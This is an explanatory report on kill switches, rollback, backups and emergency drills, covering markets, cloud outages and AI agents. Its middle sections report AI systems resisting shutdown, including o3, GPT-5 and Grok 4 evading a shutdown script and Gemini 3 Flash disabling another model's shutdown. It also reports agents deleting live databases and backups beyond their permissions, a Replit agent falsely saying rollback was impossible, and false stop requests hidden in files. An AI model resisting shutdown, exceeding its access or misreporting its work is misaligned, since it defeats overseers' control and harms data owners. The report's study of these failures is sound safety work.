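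The main argument against circuit breakers is the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it, which makes the halt more likely. *Trading Strategies during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2004) found that New York traders sped up their trading before a halt in October 1997. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how the prospect of a halt can lower prices and make them more volatile.

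China introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5 percent move halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day. The market hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, citing the magnet effect. Prices rose the next day but fell much further later in the month, so the rule was not the only reason for the selling. Its design probably made the selling worse, because the limits were low for such a volatile market and, after the first halt, prices had to fall only another 2 percentage points to end trading for the day.

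### Where a stop can act on an AI system

An AI agent depends on a model, user accounts, software tools, a network, chips and electricity, and a stop can act on any of them. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these intervention levels. Each level has an "intervention owner" with the technical ability to carry out the stop, who may not be the developer. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network stop might block one address or many, and a data centre stop might disconnect one chip or the whole building.

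Anyone stopping an incident therefore has to find its source, identify the least disruptive measure that would end it, find out who controls that measure and how to reach them, and check that it worked. An organisation can do some of this in advance by listing the owner and an emergency contact for each level.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of steps for stopping an AI system, starting with detection and ending with cutting grid power. The table shows the five steps after detection.

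| What the stop cuts off | Who controls it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credentials or network connection | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| The model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
| The data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it |
| The data centre's outside connections | Many network companies | One missed connection leaves a way out |
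| Grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running |

Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully order such a power cut. They accept that cutting the power would probably be useless against an agent that can move to other machines faster than people can find it.

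These steps may not fail independently, as backups should. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could conceal its activity, create extra accounts and deceive the people who would order a shutdown. The agent would then be a common cause of the steps' failures, and multiplying their individual failure rates would make the series look much safer than it is.

### Why people may not use the switch

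Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, thinks that shutting down AI worldwide would be almost impossible, but that a local cut-off, such as unplugging a cable, is "probably technically trivial". He told Hall that the harder problem is incentives, because a company that shuts down its system loses business and falls behind its competitors.

Perez's study of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm partly supports this view. In about 80 percent of them, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. A built-in technical mechanism stopped the system in only 32 of the other 241 incidents. In the rest, a company, regulator, court or service provider stepped in. But when a highly autonomous system had no stop available, the missing stop was usually a technical one. Most of those systems were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so this finding is little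 evidence about unplugging a server. Like other incident records, the database probably also misses many cases in which a stop prevented harm.

A broad stop also hurts people who had nothing to do with the problem. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access to Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that such shutdowns could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for them. The safe state for a hospital or bank that depends on a model has to include a way of working without it.

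The more a stop costs, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. Suppose an incident would cost $5 million, and a shutdown would prevent it but lose $100,000 in business. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the incident is real exceeds 2 percent, so an alarm from the monitor in the previous section, whose alarms are true 1 percent of the time, would not justify it. If suspending a single agent for $1,000 would also prevent the incident, that would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.02 percent. Staff can therefore use narrow stops on weak evidence and keep broad ones for when the narrow ones fail.

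This calculation leaves out the person on duty, who may get the blame for a false alarm and no credit for preventing a disaster. An organisation can reduce the pressure not to act by writing down the conditions for each stop, naming who may order it, and promising not to punish anyone who orders one in good faith. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds that American lawmakers who want kill switches have left much of this unclear, including who decides, what that person may shut off and when.

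### Whether AI models stop when told

An AI agent might work against its own shutdown, which a chemical plant cannot do. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building ways to stop AI systems in an emergency, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Three of the most capable models at the time (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5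 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

Researchers disagree about what this shows. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same setting and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to finish what it thought was its main task. When the instructions made clear that shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad adds that the original experiment covered a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from one model. Perez is less reassured, because most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message. Perez infers that a model treats such an instruction as one more consideration to weigh.

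A later study by Dawn Song and colleagues found that models protected other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in one test, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with. The article also cites Google DeepMind's finding that scheming almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language.

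The dispute matters for predicting what future models will do. If unclear instructions cause the resistance, clearer ones should remove it, but they may not help if a model resists in order to keep running. The cause matters less to someone trying to stop an agent today, because an agent that misunderstands the command can do just as much damage. *SurvAIval* (2026) therefore separates the form of resistance (arguing, delaying, concealing or interfering with the shutdown) from whether the agent still stops, since an agent may object and then comply, or agree and keep stalling.

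In one experiment, newer models usually complied with requests to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded software work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of tests, depending on the kind of work. The highest failure rate for one model on one kind of work was 11.7 percent, while two models never exceeded 0.3 percent.

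In the tests based on standard coding and command-line tasks, most of the agents that failed to comply kept working without openly refusing. Some also hurried when warned about their budget. One model wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix" before the budget ran out, much as traders sell faster when they expect a trading halt.

Most of the models complied less often when stop requests were unsigned. Fable 5's failure rate on command-line tasks rose from zero to 23 percent. But an attacker can also stop a model that readily obeys unsigned requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid false stop requests in files and data that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. A stop command therefore needs a signature that the agent, or preferably the software running it, can check.

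Biyani and colleagues did not test whether a model would try to prevent people from issuing a stop request, or how a model that had acquired harmful goals in training would behave. The software also blocked any further commands, so the tests measured how the models responded, not whether a running system would have stopped.

Even low failure rates matter when there are many agents. If each agent independently ignores one stop request in 1,000, a request sent to 1,000 agents has a 63 percent chance of leaving at least one running. If the agents are copies of one model, the same request could confuse hundreds of them.

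It is better to use a stop that doesn't need the model's cooperation. As Perez explains, a model can only output a request for an action, and ordinary software carries it out. If that software stops running commands, or the bank cancels the agent's access to an account, the model's response no longer matters. Staff can still ask the agent to stop first, which gives it a chance to finish its current step cleanly. But the cut-off should follow automatically after a few seconds, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

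### What a stopped agent leaves behind

An agent may have scheduled jobs, started other programs or passed instructions to other agents, all of which can continue after it stops. It may also stop between two steps that belong together, such as taking a customer's payment and recording the order. An agent is therefore in a safe state when nothing it started is still acting and no half-finished task is causing harm.

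Developers can make an agent easier to stop by having it work in small steps, each of which either finishes completely or has no effect. They can also give every program it starts the same temporary credentials, so that cancelling those credentials stops them all. After stopping the agent, staff should watch records it cannot change, such as payments and network traffic, for as long as its slowest scheduled job might take to run. Freezing the agent and its files is usually better than deleting them, because the people repairing the damage will need to know what it did.

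## Undoing the damage

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. How much staff can undo depends on which of three kinds of action the agent took, and one task often includes all three.

| Class of action | Example | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable from a record | An agent overwrites a settings file | Put back the saved version | The effects of anything that used the wrong settings |
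| Open to a compensating action | An agent pays an invoice twice | Get a refund from the supplier | Fees, delay and extra entries in the accounts |
| Irreversible | An agent publishes a patient's medical record | Nothing does | The harm itself |

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, uses almost the same classes. An action's class depends on both the action and the preparation for it. Deleting a file is restorable if a backup exists and irreversible otherwise. The class can also change over time. For example, nobody can recover a double payment once the supplier has gone bankrupt.

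### Checkpoints and backups

A checkpoint is a record of a system's state at one moment, saved so that staff or software can restore that state later. A backup is a copy kept apart from the system so that it survives if the system is lost. A live duplicate of a database, which many companies run in case a machine breaks, is not a backup because it copies a mistaken deletion within seconds.

Frequent checkpoints take time, and rare ones lose more work. Suppose each checkpoint takes *c* minutes, the system takes one every *T* minutes, and it has to roll back once every *M* minutes on average. Checkpoints then use up a share *c*/*T* of the time. Each rollback loses half an interval of work on average, which is a further share *T*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when

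*T* = √(2*cM*).

If a checkpoint takes one minute and an agent needs a rollback every 50 hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about 77 minutes, and checkpoints and repeated work together take up about 2.6 percent of the agent's time. The formula includes only lost time, but losing 77 minutes of payment records would be much worse than repeating 77 minutes of work, so a bank would save payment records far more often.

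The company also has to keep backups for longer than a fault might go unnoticed. If an agent has been corrupting customers' addresses for ten days, seven daily backups will all contain corrupted addresses. An older backup would have the correct addresses, but restoring the whole backup would erase ten days of orders. Staff can avoid this by restoring only the affected records, provided a log shows which ones the agent changed.

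### Pairing each step with its opposite

Rollback is not enough for a task that involves several organisations, because no company can restore another's database. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a method that suits such tasks, though it was designed to stop long transactions from holding on to parts of a database and delaying shorter ones. The method splits a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, called a saga, and lets other work run in between. Either every step succeeds, or the system runs compensating actions for the steps already completed.

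An agent buying a laptop for a customer might follow this saga:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the laptop in the warehouse | Release it |
| 2 | Charge the customer's card | Refund the charge |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the booking |
| 4 | Email a confirmation | Email a correction |

Suppose the courier refuses the booking at step three because the address is outside its area. There is no booking to cancel, so the software refunds the card and then releases the laptop, working backwards because a later step may depend on an earlier one. The customer never received a false confirmation because the designer put the email last. Designers should put steps that are likely to fail early and steps that nobody can undo at the end.

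Some effects still remain. The customer's statement shows a charge and a refund, and another customer may have gone elsewhere while the laptop was unavailable. A compensating action can also fail, for example if the customer has closed the card account. The software therefore needs to save a list of the steps it has completed and those it still has to offset, and a person needs to take over when repeated attempts fail.

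The agent's decision is harder if the courier doesn't answer at all. The booking may have failed, or it may have succeeded and only the confirmation got lost. An agent that tries again could send two couriers, and the same mistake at step two would charge the customer twice.

Sah and colleagues tested this situation by having two small open-weight models attempt tasks with and without a lost confirmation, in 2,880 pairs of runs. Without the fault, the agents completed 83.5 percent of runs. In the cases they could complete without the fault, they recovered correctly from it only 46.7 percent of the time. When the software simply retried after an error, it duplicated an action in 53 percent of trials. Newer commercial models showed a similar gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

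The standard way to prevent duplicates is to attach a unique label to each request, so that the receiving service ignores a repeat. Agents recovered every time on the three tasks whose services checked these labels, including a subscription payment and a wire transfer. The other nine services did not check them, so duplicates still occurred in 45 percent of all trials. An agent's owner can't fix this alone, but when a service ignores labels, the agent should look up whether the first request succeeded before sending another.

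### How often rollback fixes a cloud incident

A company can often withdraw a bad change to its own software, as in a staged rollout. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, which covers Microsoft's services, found that rollback was the remedy in 15.2 percent of incidents. Engineers reverted code or a software library in 8.9 percent of incidents and a configuration change in 6.3 percent. In another 13.0 percent, they corrected the configuration instead of restoring an earlier one.

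Rollback is an option only when a change caused the failure. When a machine breaks or traffic surges, there is no earlier version to return to, so these figures do not mean that rollback usually fails.

Engineers also have reasons to hesitate before rolling back. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how software teams respond to incidents, found that rollback helped resolve five incidents, while newly written fixes helped resolve seven. A release often combines several changes, and rolling it back removes the good ones with the bad. One team found rollback easy because its release contained a single change. In another incident, the team later wished it had rolled back, because that would have ended the problem and pointed to its cause. These two incidents are a good argument for small releases and for trying rollback before the diagnosis is complete.

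Rollback also leaves some stored data unchanged. If a new version has saved a day's orders in a new format, the old version may be unable to read them.

### Knight Capital

Rolling back one part of a system is safe only if the old version still works with everything around it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, restored an old version that was incompatible with the rest of its system. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened.

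Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code for this program over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. In 2005, the firm moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

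When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which did not detect that the flagged orders had already been filled and kept sending more. The staged installation probably could not have revealed this, because the trading programme that used the flag began only that day.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight could not undo the trades, which left it with billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and it lost more than $460 million on those positions.

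If Knight had first disconnected the program from the market, it would have lost much less money from a wrong guess about the cause. It had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Knight could also have staged the rollback, removing the new code from one server and watching what happened before touching the other six.

From about 8 am, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". These were a warning, but nobody had set them up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also criticised Knight's response to an earlier error. In 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data, and it took measures against that particular mistake without considering whether other programs might also send orders they should not.

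### Failures that outlast their cause

Sometimes staff undo the change that triggered a failure, but the failure continues. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in 2021. A brief trigger pushes a busy system into a bad state, and the system's reaction keeps it there.

A database that can answer 300 requests a second might normally receive 280. If the network fails for ten seconds, every program whose request failed sends it again, and demand rises towards 560 requests a second. The database slows down, more requests time out, and the programs repeat those too. Even after the network recovers, the repeated requests alone keep the database overloaded.

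Operators have to reduce the load here, usually by turning away most requests until the database catches up and then gradually admitting more. Rolling back whatever interrupted the network would not help. Designers can make this failure less likely by limiting how often a program may repeat a request and making it wait longer each time. AI agents need such limits too, because many keep trying until a task succeeds.

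In 2022, Lexiang Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports for metastable failures and concluded that they had caused at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade. Rollback is therefore a reasonable first attempt, but staff should have a way to cut load ready in case the system does not recover.

### Backups that were not there

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, discovered how weak its backups were on 31 January 2017, when an engineer who meant to clear a standby database deleted the live database's files instead. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes were left.

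GitLab had several methods of backing up or copying its data, but almost none of them helped. The regular backup had been failing because its software did not match the database version, and the mail system had rejected the emails reporting the failures. GitLab automatically copied some disks, but not the ones holding the database. Most of the data survived because the engineer had happened to make a copy for other work about six hours earlier. GitLab was offline for about 18 hours and lost the changes made since that copy, which affected roughly 5,000 projects and 700 new user accounts.

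These methods failed for different reasons, but regularly restoring the data from each backup onto a spare machine would have exposed most of the problems, such as empty backups.

### Agents that deleted live data

AI agents have since made similar mistakes, sometimes with permission to delete the backups as well.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran a command that emptied the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then claimed that rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried it anyway, and it worked because Replit's platform kept earlier versions of the database, which the command had not touched. Replit promised to separate development databases from live ones. Staff should check for themselves what they can restore, whatever the agent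 reports.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, published a more detailed account of a deletion in early 2026. He was using Claude Code with a program that builds and removes cloud equipment from a written list. The agent was supposed to remove duplicates, but it was working from an old list that included the live site. One command deleted the site's servers and its database, which contained two and a half years of students' work. It also deleted the automatic backups, because they belonged to the database and the same permissions covered them. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored the data about a day later.

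The fastest of these deletions took nine seconds. In April 2026, a coding agent was working on a test version of PocketOS, a service for car rental firms, when it ran into a problem with a password. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent looked for another way to continue and found an access key in an unrelated file. The key was meant for managing web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete stored data. With a single request, the agent deleted the live database and the backups that the hosting company, Railway, stored with it. The newest separate backup was three months old, though Railway later recovered the data.

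Nobody could have stopped a nine-second deletion by reading an alert. Grigorev and Crane got their data back because the hosting company had a copy or a recovery method that the agent could not reach, and neither customer had planned on it. A company can deliberately set up the same protection by keeping backups in a separate account that the agent cannot access and where nobody can delete a backup before a fixed date.

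### Research on agents that can go back

Few researchers have worked on undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, and only 27 offered any form of rollback, whether correcting an agent's own memory, reversing a half-finished task, or undoing an effect on the outside world such as a payment. Ways to undo outside effects were rarer still. The survey counted research papers, not products, so companies may have built more than it suggests.

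Much of the recent progress is in restoring an agent's own workspace. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's files and working memory each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint, and the software restores the files and memory and adds a short note on what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of an agent running GPT-5.4 from 62.2 to 87.8 percent.

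Partial rewinding could be worse than none. When the software restored the agent's memory but not its files, the success rate fell to 43.9 percent, probably because the agent's memory no longer matched them. When it restored both but left out the note, the rate was 51.2 percent, since the agent could repeat its mistake.

One task shows why restoring a record is better than compensating for its loss. An agent had to preserve six deliberately damaged test files, but a wrong setting made it overwrite them with working ones. Without rewinding, it later made new damaged files, which failed in the right way but did not match the originals. With rewinding, it recovered the originals and finished the task.

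The improvement may be smaller in ordinary work. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82 tasks themselves, and a checking program reported which requirement the agent had failed, so the agent got feedback on its mistakes sooner than it might elsewhere. On an existing set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose only from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. The method also can't undo network requests or anything an outside service has done, so it can't recall an email the agent sent before rewinding.

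An agent may also fail to notice that it needs to go back. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore have a reviewer check the agent's progress at intervals and whenever the agent asks. The reviewer is the same model with different instructions. If it decides on a rollback, the software looks for the latest checkpoint from before the cause of the failure. The agent keeps general lessons but not beliefs that the rollback has made false. For example, an agent that took a key from a drawer before the rollback should remember where the key is, but not think it is still holding it.

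They tested the method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require research with tools. With one model, the average success rate was 69.4 percent, against 62.9 percent for the best alternative. On the science tasks, rollback without the lessons achieved 69.4 percent, lessons without rollback 70.5 percent, and the two together 76.8 percent. But a simulated world is easy to restore, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would work for agents that deal with customers or banks.

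STRATUS, which Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built to repair faults in cloud systems without human help, is closer to real operations. Its repair agent works in batches of up to 20 commands. Before each batch, the software records the state of the system and scores the severity of the fault by counting alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. If the score is worse afterwards, it undoes the batch's commands in reverse order. It also refuses commands it cannot undo, or replaces them with ones it can.

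STRATUS fixed nine of 13 faults in a test system when it could undo failed attempts and try again. It fixed two with only one attempt per fault, and three when it could retry but not undo, which suggests that failed repairs had left the system harder to fix. The tests used GPT-4o, a much weaker model than today's. The guarantee that STRATUS never leaves a system worse off covers only what the score measures. Deleting an unused archive would set off no alerts, so the only protection is to refuse or replace the command before it runs.

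Before an agent takes an action, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether it can be undone. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and what is lost by reversing it, such as a cancellation fee. The software uses this to score how reversible a proposed action is, from 0 to 1. A sequence gets the score of its least reversible step, and the software blocks anything below 0.8.

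Six models handled customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and POLAR improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. With POLAR, four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 points higher on the airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models often did worse, and one fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the shop tasks. The scores measure only completed tasks, so POLAR may have prevented some serious mistakes that they don't reflect. Still, a customer who asks for something irreversible, such as a final sale, usually wants it, and a rule that blocks every such action will block much of an agent's useful work.

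Most of this evidence comes from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, found only one study of such methods in agent applications in real use.

### Using delay to keep actions reversible

A company can often postpone an irreversible action without blocking it. Until the delay ends, staff can cancel the action at little cost.

- With soft deletion, the system hides a file at once but erases it only after a set period, often 30 days. STRATUS does something similar when it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.
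- With a payment hold, the bank reserves the money on a customer's card but does not transfer it until the shop confirms. If the laptop purchase used a hold at step two, the failure at step three would require no refund.
- With scheduled sending, a message waits in a queue for a few minutes or hours before it leaves.

Each of these fails if the agent can end the delay on its own. Railway already delayed deletions, but the agent at PocketOS used an older route into the system, which had no delay. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

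A delay also has to be longer than the time people need to notice a problem and cancel the action. Suppose that time averages *m* minutes and varies at random, with the same chance of discovery in every minute. A delay of *D* minutes then catches a share

1 − e^(−*D*/*m*)

of the harmful actions. If staff need ten minutes on average, a half-hour delay catches 95 percent. If they need a day, it catches about 2 percent. A company with weak monitoring therefore gains little from short delays.

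Delaying every action mostly holds up harmless ones. Suppose one message in 10,000 would cause $5,000 of damage. A delay that catches 95 percent of these harmful messages saves an average of about 48 cents per message sent, so it is worthwhile if the wait costs less than that. A half-hour wait probably costs less for a monthly newsletter, but not for a reply to a customer waiting in a chat window.

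Soft deletion takes up storage. A company that deletes 1 percent of its data each day and keeps the deleted data for 30 days needs about 30 percent more space. Soft deletion also preserves data that someone may have had good reason to erase, such as a customer's medical details, and a thief who breaks in during those 30 days can still steal them. A payment hold ties up the customer's money, and it expires after some days whether or not anyone has found the mistake.

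## Rehearsing the response

Backups, payment holds and kill switches help only if people can use them under pressure, often before anyone knows what has gone wrong. Drills are meant to prepare people for this. But a drill can rehearse only failures that somebody has thought of, so its value against unanticipated failures depends on how well practice on one failure carries over to another.

In a tabletop exercise, participants sit together and describe what they would do. In an operations-based exercise, they do it in real time, with real equipment or a simulator. Tabletop exercises are cheaper and work well for introducing a new plan. However, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) note in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* that practice under pressure has revealed errors that discussion missed.

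### Pilots facing unfamiliar emergencies

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well pilots' training carries over to emergencies presented in unfamiliar ways. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots in the study responded correctly when they faced simulated emergencies just as they had practised them. When the researchers presented the same emergencies differently, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

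*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle…* lists the emergencies as a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Pilots had a procedure for each, so the experiment tested whether they could recognise a known problem in an unfamiliar form. A problem with no procedure would probably have been even harder.

A Dutch experiment published in 2018 tested whether less predictable training would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type that few of them knew well. Each pilot practised 14 short flights in which either an engine or the rudder failed. Ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and repeated nearly identical flights. The other ten often knew only that something would fail, and their flights varied in the order and timing of the failures and in the wind.

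All twenty pilots then took off from a different airport for a surprise test. The right engine lost more than half its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each fault separately but had never had to land with both. Slowing down to land was dangerous because at low speed the controls could no longer counter the uneven push of the engines. The pilots had to work out that it was safer to land fast, or to come down steeply with little power.

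Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time.

The pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to their practice, an airspeed indicator that gave falsely low readings. The group with varied training identified the problem in 118 seconds on average and the other group in 136 seconds, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few pilots. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven engine power affects an aircraft, which they could apply to a new combination of faults. The experiment gives no clear evidence that varied practice made them better at handling surprises in general. The tests came soon after about half an hour of practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last.

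Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, reviewed the wider research for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They argue that modern aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write a procedure for each, so pilots also need to practice solving problems. They judged that it was not yet possible to pool the results of many studies in a formal meta-analysis.

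People who design drills should also distinguish surprise from startle. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used rare, unfamiliar or hard-to-explain events to surprise pilots, and sudden, loud or threatening events to startle them. A drill that combines a loud siren with a well-known fault may startle staff, but it gives them little practice in working out what is wrong.

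### Checklists for surgical crises

Alexander Arriaga, Atul Gawande and colleagues tested whether written instructions help surgical teams in a crisis. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), 17 operating-room teams worked through 106 simulated crises. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and relied on memory for the rest. Teams missed 6 percent of life-saving steps with the checklists and 23 percent without them. Every team did better with the checklists.

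The crises included a severe allergic reaction and gas bubbles in the bloodstream, according to AHRQ (2013), the US health research agency that funded the trial. These are rare for any one doctor but well known to medicine, and the researchers had written a checklist for them, so the trial did not test how teams respond to crises nobody had anticipated. It also measured whether teams completed the right steps in a simulator, not whether real patients survived.

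Other trials had similar results. *Cognitive aids in the management of clinical emergencies*, a review of 13 randomised trials, found that checklists and similar aids reduced missed steps from 43 to 11 percent. But *The use of cognitive aids during emergencies in anesthesia* describes three simulator studies in which participants using such aids did no better, or took longer and made more wrong diagnoses. A checklist for one known problem may do harm if it draws attention to the wrong diagnosis.

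One of the simulated crises in Arriaga's trial was an unexplained drop in blood pressure. A checklist for this can start from the symptom, so a doctor can use it before knowing the cause. Nuclear plants adopted the same approach after the Three Mile Island accident. Earlier emergency procedures had required operators to identify the accident before they could choose instructions. The newer ones tell operators how to keep the reactor core covered and cooled, whatever has gone wrong. A software company could write similar instructions for an account that is spending too much or a service that has stopped responding.

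### Emergency exercises and real emergencies

The evidence on large emergency exercises is weaker. In 2017, Skryabina et al. reviewed 86 studies of exercises for health workers. Participants usually gained knowledge and confidence, and their organisations often discovered gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at the long-term effect on people's work or on the response to a real emergency.

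More recent work has not filled this gap. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) still describes the effect of exercises on real emergencies as "an underdeveloped area of research". Only six of the 15 studies it reviewed gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. In *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments*, average scores rose by 34.8 percentage points after a field exercise, but the 17 participants were rating their own abilities, and people who have just completed an exercise may feel readier than they are.

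*Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports a better measure, taken by observers. Four Swiss hospital pharmacies each took part in two exercises, at least four months apart, based on a road accident and a terrorist attack. The pharmacies completed 69 percent of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84 percent in the second. The time needed to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. There was no comparison group, and after the first exercise three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved its own. Practice may therefore not explain all of the improvement, although prompting people to write a plan is one purpose of an exercise.

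Real emergencies rarely follow an exercise soon enough for anyone to study whether it helped, but one did in Manchester. In March 2017, the city's health services held two exercises to test a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. In one, 108 people discussed an incident with about 400 casualties. The other simulated a bombing and shooting at the airport, with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

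Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain that year. They received 86 replies, 79 of them from people involved in the Manchester response, and interviewed 21 people. Those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared, and some said recent practice had helped them coordinate and adapt. The main measures were the workers' own opinions, and workers chose whether to reply, so Skryabina and colleagues overstate the findings when they call them strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response. The airport scenario was also so similar to the real attack that the study provides little evidence about failures nobody expected.

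A public inquiry later found serious failures in other parts of the response. The fire service took more than two hours to reach the arena. An exercise in 2016 had already shown that the police officer in charge of coordinating the first response could become overloaded, but the police had not fixed the problem.

A less realistic exercise is sometimes better value. The airport exercise used the Emergo Train System, which represents casualties and staff with markers on boards. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, a summary of Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), reports that this creates time pressure and coordination problems similar to a live drill's, at much lower cost. An organisation that can afford one live exercise might learn more from several cheaper ones with different scenarios.

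### The UK and South Korea before COVID-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was designed for influenza. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The scenario began seven weeks into the outbreak, so participants practised coping with a disease that had already spread rather than stopping one early.

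South Korea held a much smaller exercise on 17 December 2019, two weeks before China reported the outbreak in Wuhan. About two dozen specialists were given a scenario in which a South Korean family returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia, and had to work out how to identify the virus, test for it and find other cases. Lee Sang-won, one of the officials involved, told Reuters that the scenario's match with later events was blind luck, but that the exercise had saved a lot of time in developing a test. By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded about 900 deaths from COVID-19, and the UK more than 70,000.

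South Korea might have done well in 2020 even without the December exercise, in which it rehearsed its response to an unknown disease. It had been through a real outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, and afterwards it changed its laws so that officials could approve tests quickly and trace infected people's contacts.

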